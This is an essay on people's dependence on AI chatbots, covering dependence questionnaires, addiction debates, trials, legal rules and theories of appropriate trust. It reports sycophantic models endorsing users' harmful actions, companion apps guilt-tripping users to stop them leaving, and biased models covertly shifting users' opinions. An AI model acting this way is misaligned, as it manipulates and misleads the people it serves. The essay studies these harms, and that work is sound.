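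In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) wrote 26 statements about using LLMs, tested them on 526 British users and kept 12. Six measure instrumental dependence and six relational dependence. Respondents think of the LLM they use most and rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Coşkun Aslan and colleagues tested a Turkish version on 387 people, and Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, tested a Spanish one on 386. The table gives the average answers to half of the statements.

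| Statement | Type of dependence | Britain | Türkiye | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions | Instrumental | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making | Instrumental | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy | Instrumental | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| I share details about my private life with it | Relational | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
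| I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion | Relational | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone | Relational | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Only one of these averages is above 3.5, the middle of the scale, so the typical user mildly disagrees with most of the statements. The differences between countries may not mean much, because the British and Spanish participants came from a paid online panel, while about two-thirds of the Turkish participants were students.

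The two kinds of dependence seem to be separate. People who agreed with one instrumental statement tended to agree with the others, and the same was true of the relational statements. In Britain, a standard measure of this consistency, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for the instrumental statements and 0.91 for the relational ones. A statistical model with two kinds of dependence also fitted the British answers much better than a model with one. *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model* reports the same division among 402 German speakers. The two-part model fitted the Spanish answers less well, with a misfit score of 0.10, when researchers usually want 0.08 or less. In Türkiye, 55 people filled in the questionnaire again a week later, and their first and second scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so the answers were fairly stable.

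The LLM-D12 questionnaire borrows some ideas from addiction research. The psychologist Mark Griffiths has argued that every addiction has six components: salience (the activity dominates a person's life), mood modification (it changes how she feels), tolerance (she needs more of it to get the same effect), withdrawal (she is distressed when she stops), conflict (it causes trouble with other people or within herself) and relapse (she returns to it after giving it up). Coşkun Aslan and colleagues consider that the LLM-D12 captures the first four. It deliberately omits relapse because its makers wanted to measure how strongly people depend on an LLM, not diagnose an illness in which they have lost control. People also have to try to stop before they can relapse, and most users have never tried.

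The 12 statements cover withdrawal (feeling uneasy without the LLM) and change of mood (feeling less alone). Tolerance is harder to find. The closest statement is about losing track of time, but a person can lose track of time reading a novel without needing to read more and more to get the same effect.

Yankouskaya and colleagues think dependence on LLMs is a new pattern rather than a branch of internet addiction. They note that several questionnaire statements resembling addiction symptoms, such as one about controlling the time spent, were removed because they performed badly. But the wording of the statements may explain the failures better than their content does. All seven statements that failed the initial quality check were worded in reverse, so that agreeing meant less dependence, and people often misread such statements. The only reversed statement that was kept was also the weakest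 relational one in Spain, and Coşkun Aslan and colleagues dropped it from the Turkish version.

A high score also does not show that a person would struggle without the LLM. The researchers compared scores with answers to other questionnaires, and people with higher scores also trusted the LLM more and reported more signs of internet addiction. The researchers did not test how high scorers managed without the LLM.

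### Whether such scales turn a habit into a disorder

In *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (*Addictive Behaviors*, 2025), Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux object to the idea of chatbot addiction. They argue that researchers have taken the symptoms of drug addiction, replaced the drug with "ChatGPT", and treated people who agree with the resulting statements as ill. An addiction has to seriously damage someone's life, and the studies had hardly looked for such damage. According to Bursa's *Study* (2025), the three found no solid scientific evidence that clinical addiction to tools like ChatGPT exists.

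Some researchers have been quick to name disorders. The editorial *ChatGPT Dependency Disorder in Healthcare Practice* applies its term to "potential overreliance or attachment" among health workers. That description could fit a nurse who likes the program and uses it every day.

Questionnaires about dependence can mislead because reliance that no one considers a problem can also score highly. British users gave their LLMs an average of 3.3 on the statement "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". A short-sighted driver deciding whether she has room to overtake a lorry might give her glasses a 6, and a bookkeeper deciding whether his firm can afford a van might give his calculator a 5. By this measure, people depend more on glasses than on chatbots, which is probably true.

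The relational statements separate chatbots from ordinary tools, since spectacles and calculators would score 1 on feeling less alone, but they do not separate chatbots from people. Liam Satchell and colleagues made this point in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* (2021) by rewriting a social media addiction scale to ask about spending time with friends in person. Under a common type of cut-off, 69% of their 807 participants qualified as addicted to their friends.

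In 2007, John Charlton and Ian Danforth surveyed players of an online game and found that conflict, withdrawal and relapse were better signs of addiction than thinking about the game a lot, feeling a buzz from it or wanting to play more. Those last three were common among players who were merely keen. If the same is true of chatbots, the LLM-D12 omits two of the better signs of addiction, because it has no statement about conflict or relapse. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) makes a related criticism of scales that add all the answers into one total and use it to classify people as healthy or ill.

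The word "addiction" can also change what people report. To Vima's *Could it be that we aren't as addicted to social media* describes an experiment with 824 adults in which researchers suggested to some that frequent Instagram use might be an addiction. Many then called themselves addicted even though they had no real symptoms.

Defenders of the research can reply that ChatGPT was less than three years old when the "AIholic" paper appeared, so evidence of serious damage had little time to accumulate. Some evidence has appeared since. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports on a 2026 study there that found patterns of use that users said were affecting their daily lives. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intense chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction because, in vulnerable people,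 it may reinforce false beliefs and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Such reports can show that some people come to harm, but not how many, or whether the chatbot started their problems.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yankouskaya and colleagues themselves warn that addiction criteria may make useful habits look like illness. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of the research, notes that no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots exists, and *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reviews the evidence without proposing one. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder suggests what a diagnosis would require. A player must have lost control over gaming, put it before other parts of life and kept going despite harm, usually for at least a year. No score on the LLM-D12 establishes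 any of that. The objection is a good reason not to diagnose people with a questionnaire, but it does not show that the kidney patient who cannot choose a painkiller without a chatbot has no problem.

### A month with a chatbot

Surveys have repeatedly found that people who confide in chatbots are lonelier than others. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of Danish high school students in which those who chatted with a bot as they would with a friend were lonelier and felt less supported than non-users. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 users of Replika, an AI companion app, in which people who rated their relationship with it more highly had more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. Such surveys cannot show whether using chatbots causes loneliness or results from it.

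Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI investigated this question in a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and the participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly divided them into nine groups, each combining one way of talking (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more expressive voice) with one kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or whatever they liked).

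The groups ended up much alike. People who had personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but tended to become less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used voice seemed a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage faded among people who talked for longer, especially to the neutral voice.

The strongest pattern was linked to time spent with the chatbot, not to the assigned groups. Participants who used it more finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they saw less of other people. But the researchers set only a daily minimum, and participants chose how much longer to talk. Someone whose marriage broke up during the trial might have used the chatbot more and been lonelier because of the breakup. The trial can therefore show the effects of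 the voice and the topic, but not of heavy use. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

A later British trial gives better evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, which covers experiments with 3,532 people. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, then randomly assigned people to different settings. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship. Addiction researchers have long regarded this gap between wanting and liking as a warning sign. The month of conversation had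 no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment than extreme ones.

### Flattery

Chatbots often agree with people too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train them partly on users' ratings, and users tend to rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a days-old update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it praised almost anything users proposed. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

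*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

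The word "dependence" in the title overstates what the experiments found. Wanting to return after one conversation is closer to an ordinary preference. Still, the people who got worse advice about their quarrels were also the keenest to come back. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar in experiments with 3,285 people who discussed political topics. Participants enjoyed a flattering chatbot more than one that disagreed with them, and thought it less biased. This makes flattery harder to guard against than a lack of skill, because users have little reason to suspect it.

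Some companion apps go beyond flattery and, unlike a calculator, discourage users from leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In the researchers' experiments, such tactics made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Many stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

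Interviews give some idea of how instrumental and relational dependence can combine. For a study in *Applied Cognitive Psychology*, Zeineb Farhat of the ISC Paris business school interviewed 45 daily ChatGPT users in France, aged 18 to 25. According to IT之家's *研究：用户过度依赖ChatGPT可能导致独立思考能力下降* (2026), some said their attention spans had shortened, they remembered less and they had begun to doubt their own judgement in everyday decisions. Some heavy users preferred talking to ChatGPT to talking to friends, teachers or colleagues, and a few felt distinctly uneasy when it was unavailable. Others, who used it selectively to try out ideas, said they had become more confident and creative. Such interviews can show that these experiences exist, but people are poor judges of their own memory, and Farhat did not claim that her findings applied to other groups.

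### When companies take a chatbot away

Withdrawing a product is a rough test of how attached people were to it. In February 2023, shortly after the Italian data protection authority acted against the Replika app, the company stopped its AI companions from taking part in erotic role-play. The companions kept their names and faces and could still chat, but many users said their partner had gone cold or died. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month.

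De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt that the update had replaced their companion with someone else, and those who did were more likely to mourn. In further studies, users of AI companions said they felt closer to the companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of various other products. This is one of the few direct comparisons between AI and other possessions, and it suggests that people's attachment to AI does differ. But the participants had chosen an app that sells companionship, and some of their answers were predictions of how they would feel.

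The reaction to losing GPT-4o was more surprising, because OpenAI had sold it as a general-purpose assistant. The company removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o and found that some users had built their work around it, while others had lost what they considered a friend. A new model could do most of the same work, often better, so lost usefulness cannot fully explain the protests. Replacing a model can also change the personality people are attached to, which does not happen when they replace a tool such as a pair of glasses.

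OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The share of devoted users was probably higher among paying customers, the only people who could still choose it. Still, most people seem to have moved on without complaint. Such people do not post about the change, so studies of the protests are weak evidence of how common strong attachment is.

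In *Deletion, departure, death*, Jaime Banks (2024) studied how 58 users of the companion app Soulmate reacted to its closure in 2023. Some grieved as they would for a person, while others were indifferent. Some tried to recreate their companion on another app, which suggests that they thought of it as something they could move.

### Phones, television friends and robot dogs

People also become anxious when they lose access to older technology. In a 2015 experiment by Russell Clayton and colleagues, 40 iPhone users did word puzzles while their phones rang out of reach. Their heart rates and blood pressure rose, they felt more anxious and they solved fewer puzzles. But a ringing phone usually means that another person is trying to get in touch, so it is hard to tell whether these effects came from being separated from the phone or from missing a call.

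Social media connects people to other people, whereas a chatbot is itself the other party in the relationship. Saracini, Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani, in *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, regard this as a main difference between the two technologies. They also distinguish bonds with chatbots from one-sided bonds with media figures, which psychologists call parasocial relationships. A television character behaves the same way whoever is watching, whereas a chatbot adapts to the user and so gives the impression that the feeling is mutual.

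People can miss television characters too. Keren Eyal and Jonathan Cohen (2006) questioned 279 students after the last episode of the comedy *Friends*. Those who had felt closest to their favourite character were the most upset, and lonelier students were also more upset, but the distress was generally milder than after losing a real friend. Some users of AI companions seem to suffer much more. The comparison is not quite fair, since the students were ordinary viewers and the grieving users are a small, self-selected group. A fairer study would follow everyone who used a chatbot in the month before it closed.

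People grew attached to robots before LLMs existed. Sony stopped repairing its early robot dogs, called Aibo, in 2014, and a Buddhist temple near Tokyo has since held funerals for hundreds of them. An Aibo could not hold a conversation, but it moved, responded to its owner and seemed to have moods. LLMs add language, so people can talk about a divorce at any hour with a system that remembers earlier conversations.

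Attachment to AI differs more from attachment to most tools than from attachment to pets, fictional characters and friends. Such attachment is also not typical. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With some 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI based the estimate on conversations, using its own criteria, and may have missed people who never tell the chatbot that they need it.

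### Would people be as attached to a system they understood?

The evidence suggests that people can become attached to things they understand. A child can know that her teddy bear is only stuffing and still be unable to sleep without it. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with his chatbot ELIZA, although its rules were simple enough to print in an article. Most Replika users know they are talking to a program. Saracini and colleagues think that users set this knowledge aside when they find the replies supportive, particularly if people in their lives have been unreliable.

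People may become more attached to an AI system when they do not understand how it works. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Adam Waytz and colleagues found that people were more likely to say a computer had a mind of its own if it often malfunctioned, and that they attributed more of a mind to gadgets whose behaviour they could not predict. The researchers explained that people treat things as persons to make sense of them. Users have more reason to do this with a chatbot that no one can explain than with a machine whose behaviour they can predict.

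The effects of conversation and opacity are hard to separate because only LLMs converse well enough to be companions for long, and all LLMs are opaque. Researchers could teach half of a group of new users how LLMs work, teach the other half something unrelated, and compare their attachment after a month. The lessons would still not explain why an LLM gave a particular reply. Users who took them might stop believing that someone is in there but still find comfort in being answered, which may be what people miss.

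Opacity matters more for who controls an attachment to AI than for how strong the attachment is. A user whose AI companion begs her to stay cannot see whether it learned to do this from novels or whether the company trained it to increase the time she spends on the app. If the company publishes the companion's instructions and training aims, she can find out without understanding how the model works. She may remain just as fond of it, but she will know whether it was designed to serve someone else's interests.

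### Emotional dependence in law

China treats emotional dependence itself as a harm. Its rules on humanlike AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. It barred providers from designing a service to replace people's social contact, control their psychology or make them addicted. Providers would have to assess how dependent each user was and step in if they found signs of addiction. They would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave, and give notice before withdrawing a feature.

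California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is more cautious. It covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use to keep people playing, but legislators removed this provision. The law now mainly addresses deception, suicide and sexual content involving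 minors, and does not try to prevent dependence in adults who know that their companion is a program.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human would probably do little for people who already know it. The Chinese approach addresses dependence more directly but requires companies to measure it, which psychologists cannot yet do well. Hours of use are easy to count but are a poor guide to dependence. To judge dependence from what people write, a company would have to analyse their most private conversations, and it would then also know which users would find it hardest to leave.

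Both laws target relational dependence. Neither a warning after two hours nor a reminder that a chatbot is not human would help someone like the kidney patient, whose dependence would be instrumental.

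## What separates healthy from unhealthy reliance

Long use often isn't a sign of trouble, though the two-hour reminders in China's draft rules are based on the idea that it is. A woman with type 1 diabetes, who would die without insulin, may wear an insulin pump day and night that takes readings from a sensor under her skin and adjusts her dose every few minutes. She could not adjust the dose that often herself, and her doctors would worry only if she stopped using the pump.

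Being unable to do without something is also a poor test of unhealthy reliance. A surgeon cannot operate without an anaesthetist, and few people in cities could feed themselves if the shops closed for a month. People accept such needs because the help is good and will probably remain available. Light use can also be unsafe. A man who asks a chatbot only one question a year may ask whether to stop taking his blood thinners before having a tooth out, follow a wrong answer and have a stroke.

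People who are psychologically dependent on something feel unable to cope without it, and sometimes they are right, as a diabetic is about her insulin. But a kidney patient who feels she cannot choose a painkiller without a chatbot is probably wrong, and her mistake leaves her waiting for it to come back online when she could act.

### Trust that matches the system

Engineers faced the problem of unhealthy reliance with autopilots and control rooms long before chatbots. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two forms of it. Misuse is relying on automation after unknowingly breaking an assumption it depends on, and disuse is rejecting automation that could have helped. Radiologists who ignore an accurate program therefore have a reliance problem, as they would if they believed everything it reported.

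The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 after about a day off course. A loose cable had cut off its satellite signal, and the receiver then estimated the ship's position from speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. The display indicated the change in very small letters, but the officers kept trusting the receiver, which had been accurate on every earlier voyage.

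The remedy is to calibrate trust as well as reliance. According to Lee and See, trust guides people's reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. If so, relying on a system one does not fully understand is not necessarily unhealthy. The ship's officers did not need to know how the receiver calculated a position as long as they knew when to doubt it.

A chatbot's average accuracy can mislead users. If it is right about 99% of questions on cooking and 80% of questions on drug interactions, a user who expects about 90% on both will trust its cooking answers too little and its drug answers too much.

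### Counting good and bad reliance

Researchers have often measured reliance by how much advice people accept. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that appropriate reliance is harder to measure, because it requires people to accept helpful advice and reject unhelpful advice. Someone who already had the right answer may also seem to follow good advice without having relied on it.

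Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two rates from the rest. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the exact definitions:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of all those in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
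- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she ends up right, out of all those in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

In plainer terms, the rates measure how often she switches when she should and how often she holds firm when she should.

An invented example shows how the two rates combine. A person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and would get 70 right by herself. An AI system gets 80 right, and its errors are independent of hers. Both are then right in 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 cases and both wrong in 6. In 24 cases only the AI is right, and in 14 only the person is. If she switches in 75% of the 24 and holds firm in 50% of the 14, she ends up right in

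56 + 18 + 7 = 81 cases.

| How she uses the AI | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70 |
| Always defers to it | 80 |
| Switches in 75% of cases where she should, holds firm in 50% | 81 |
| Always recognises which of them is right | 94 |

Her deliberation gets her one more case right than blind deference would, although perfect discrimination would have gotten her 14 more. If she held firm in fewer than 6 of those 14 cases (about 43%), she would do worse than if she had deferred blindly.

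She also contributes less if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If both are wrong in 16 cases instead of 6, she gets only 84 right even if she always picks the correct answer when either of them has it. With the same two rates as before, she gets 78.5, which is worse than deferring. Schemmer and colleagues add that if she can't detect any pattern in the AI's errors, she should follow whichever of them is more accurate on average rather than judge case by case.

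It is hard to get people to accept correct advice more often and also reject wrong advice more often. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only which features had mattered, but they held firm against wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, without any sign that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

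Researchers also disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. Suppose a person and an AI both start with wrong answers, and the person then finds the right one. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes one scheme that classifies this as appropriate reliance and another that classifies it as "beneficial under-reliance". Schemmer's measure leaves the case out. The review finds little research on whether these measures are valid across different kinds of task.

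Neither of Schemmer's rates takes account of what happens when the AI is unavailable. Suppose the person in the example loses access on one day in ten and still gets 70% right unaided. Her overall accuracy is

0.9 × 81% + 0.1 × 70% = 79.9%.

Another user always defers, and his unaided accuracy has decayed to 55%. He gets

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 55% = 77.5%.

The overall gap between them is only 2.4 percentage points, but most of it comes from the days without AI, when he gets 45 questions in 100 wrong and she gets 30. If they lost access on only one day in a hundred, the gap would shrink to 1.1 points. The argument for keeping a skill therefore depends heavily on how often people will need it and how much harm their mistakes will do on those days.

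### How far to defer to a better system

As AI systems improve, a person loses more accuracy by overruling them. If the AI in the example gets 95 cases right instead of 80, and she switches and holds firm at the same rates as before, she gets about 90 right, compared with 95 if she always deferred. The odds that the AI is right when they disagree rise from less than two to one to about eight to one, so she needs a much better reason to overrule it.

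Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the track-record argument. It supports preemptionism, the view that people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a more reliable authority, because mixing the two will make them less accurate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but thinks preemptionism is riskier with them than with human experts. A system's success may lead users to assume that it has considered everything they know. Its output also shows none of the hesitation or muddled reasoning that can reveal a bad expert.

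Lange prefers to treat an AI system's output as a strong reason that people add to their own. On his account, a user should defer to a proven system unless one of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A human expert or another AI system of comparable reliability disagrees.
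- The user knows something relevant that the system plausibly did not consider.

The kidney patient has reason to doubt that her chatbot meets the first condition, unless somebody has tested it on kidney questions. Lange concludes that few current systems easily qualify for deference, though some medical imaging programs come close. The last condition would matter if she had only one kidney and had not told the chatbot. Lange allows her to add that fact and ask again, which is probably wiser than trying to correct the advice herself.

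Lange's view is closer to preemptionism than it first appears, since a user who finds none of these conditions defers. Whether her reliance is healthy then depends on how well she recognises them. Lange also argues that experts will keep their skills because they have to watch for exceptions, but this seems optimistic. A doctor who looks out for unusual patients gets practice at noticing them, but much less at diagnosing ordinary ones.

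### When to stop asking questions

People cannot monitor everything they rely on. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that one kind of trust means no longer asking whether something will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope does not think about whether it will hold, and Nguyen goes to the events on his online calendar without wondering whether they are real. Unlike most theories of trust, Nguyen's does not require the trusted party to have something like goodwill, so it applies to ropes and also to chatbots, whether or not chatbots have minds.

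Relying on something without questioning it is often sensible. A climber who kept re-estimating the strength of her rope would have less attention for the climb, and Wood and Rebera similarly suggest treating practical judgement as a resource that can run out. But someone who has stopped asking whether a thing is reliable will also find it harder to notice when that changes. Climbers deal with this by inspecting the rope before a climb and discarding it after a severe fall, so they don't have to think about it while climbing. A chatbot has no visible wear for its users to check, and the company may change the model between one question and the next.

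Unquestioning trust can also have limits built into it. Naeem and Hauser imagine Amna, who has an earpiece like Saira's that stays silent about closed doors. She learns to believe it when it speaks and to conclude nothing from its silence, and in time she does this without thinking. She can learn the rule because the fault is simple and she encounters it often. Naeem and Hauser accept that rare or apparently random failures are much harder to learn.

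### Skill and values within one area

Reliance on AI can affect people's autonomy as well as their accuracy. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) ask whether people keep domain-specific autonomy, meaning control over their own decisions within a particular area of skill, such as medicine or investment. This autonomy requires competence in the area and values that are the person's own, and someone can lose it in one area while keeping it in others.

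A competent user knows when to interrupt the work and check. Radiographers can see that a patient has not held her breath during a scan, and pilots learn what to do when each warning light comes on. AI systems seldom give such signals. Buijsman and colleagues also distinguish losing a skill from losing confidence in it, and cite research in which doctors became less sure of their own diagnoses after relying on AI. That loss of confidence is close to psychological dependence, and it can make someone defer to the AI even when she is right.

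Values can shift without people noticing. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, which Buijsman and colleagues describe, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from a language model that favoured one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards the model's side. Only 10% noticed the bias when the model agreed with them, and 30% when it disagreed. Buijsman and colleagues fear that many such shifts could add up to values that a person never chose, though the experiment covered only a single session. Friends and newspapers change people's opinions too. Buijsman and colleagues object to changes a person cannot become aware of, because she has no chance to decide whether she agrees with them.

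Losing a skill may not be unhealthy in every case. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be no worse off if he writes better code with AI than he ever did alone. Reliance seems more worrying when people's main job is to correct a machine. In one study, consultants who started from a language model's draft did 23% worse at solving problems than those who did the writing themselves. In a Swedish breast-screening study, by contrast, a radiologist and an AI system each read the scans independently, and either could send a woman for further tests. Together they found more cancers than the usual two radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising reading scans.

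### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments cannot show how often people hand over too much to AI in daily life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study largely from Anthropic, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

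One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrub. It could pressure her to rank economic needs above wildlife, which she would not do on reflection. Or it could draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

The researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone really values. They had Claude rate this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating could mean that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion, or that the user was handing over decisions across many parts of her life. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user's regret.

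| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018% |
| Signs of actually distorted value judgements | None found |

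The overall rates understate the problem for some uses. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of all conversations. Some users asked for romantic messages word for word, apparently sent them and came back for the next one. A few later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Some of the most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first.

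Sharma and colleagues treat dependence as an "amplifying factor" rather than as disempowering in itself. Conversations with more signs of dependence also tended to have more disempowerment potential. They treat deference the same way, since it can be voluntary and appropriate, and they see no harm in a sailor forgetting how to steer by the stars after getting GPS. Their definition concerns what happens to a person in a situation, not which abilities she keeps, so by that definition little would have been wrong at the water company until the day the pressure rose.

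In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who seemed to have acted against their own values gave much lower ratings, often because they regretted what they had done. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Training a chatbot on such ratings alone could make the problem worse. The researchers tested one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training and found that it did not clearly encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

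The study covers one company's product and examines each conversation separately. Someone who regrets a message the following week may never tell the chatbot, so the figures for actual harm are probably too low. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since "mild" counts as a match when a person chose "moderate". Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models or the people rating them had changed.

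### Six criteria and five people

These accounts leave different things out. Calibration ignores what happens during an outage, and the Anthropic study ignores skills that people may need later. Together they suggest that reliance is healthy to the extent that it meets six criteria:

- **Good grounds for trust:** there is evidence that the system is reliable for this purpose, and its fluency or popularity does not count.
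- **Calibration:** the person relies on it less where it is more often wrong.
- **Skills kept where errors are costly:** someone can still do the work, or check it, when a mistake would do serious harm.
- **A way out:** people can stop using the system, or survive its failure, at a bearable cost.
- **Considered approval:** the person would still approve of relying on it if she knew how it affected her and had spent some time without it.
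- **Someone answerable:** an identifiable person or organisation has to explain failures and put them right.

The insulin pump user is the most dependent of the five people, and she does well on all six criteria. Regulators approved her pump for a single purpose. She can check its sensor with a finger-prick test, and she carries an insulin pen because a pump failure can make her dangerously ill within hours. She remembers life with injections and prefers the pump. Its maker has to answer for faults. In 2024, for example, after reports of 224 injuries, the American company Tandem recalled a phone app that was draining its pumps' batteries.

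Airline pilots have very good reason to trust the autopilot, and investigators will hold somebody to account if it fails, but relying on it is still dangerous if pilots lack the skill to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Handing control back to the pilots is a safeguard only if they can fly the aircraft in the conditions that caused the autopilot to disconnect, so airlines make them rehearse such failures in simulators.

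A trainee programmer may trust an AI as much as its accuracy warrants and still rely on it in an unhealthy way. If the AI writes correct code nine times out of ten and she does so only four times, accepting its code makes her more accurate today. But in a few years her employer will expect her to review such code, and she will never have learned how. By contrast, the programmer whom Buijsman and colleagues excuse already knew what good code looked like. The trainee would probably do better to ask for hints, which in most of the randomised comparisons left learners with more skill than direct answers did. She might prefer hints herself if her manager gave her time.

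A widower who talks to a companion app every evening may get comfort from it, and calibration hardly applies to comfort, which isn't correct or incorrect. It does apply to claims the app makes, such as that his daughter is selfish. Considered approval matters most in his case. In the month-long British trial, people became more attached to relationship-seeking chatbots while enjoying them less, so his opinion after a month should count for more than his opinion on the first night. If he knows how the company makes its money, still sees his friends and would cope if the app shut down, these criteria give no reason to call his reliance unhealthy.

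When a judge relies on a computer's risk score, the defendant suffers for its mistakes, so her approval of the program counts for little. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept its workings secret. The court ruled that a score must not be decisive and that judges must receive written warnings about its limits. Such warnings may help judges decide how much to trust a score, but a defendant still cannot examine how the program weighed his answers. Giving a human the final decision may not protect him either. Wood and Rebera note that people who supervise a machine may not understand it well enough to intervene, or may be too inclined to believe it.

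### Where the criteria conflict

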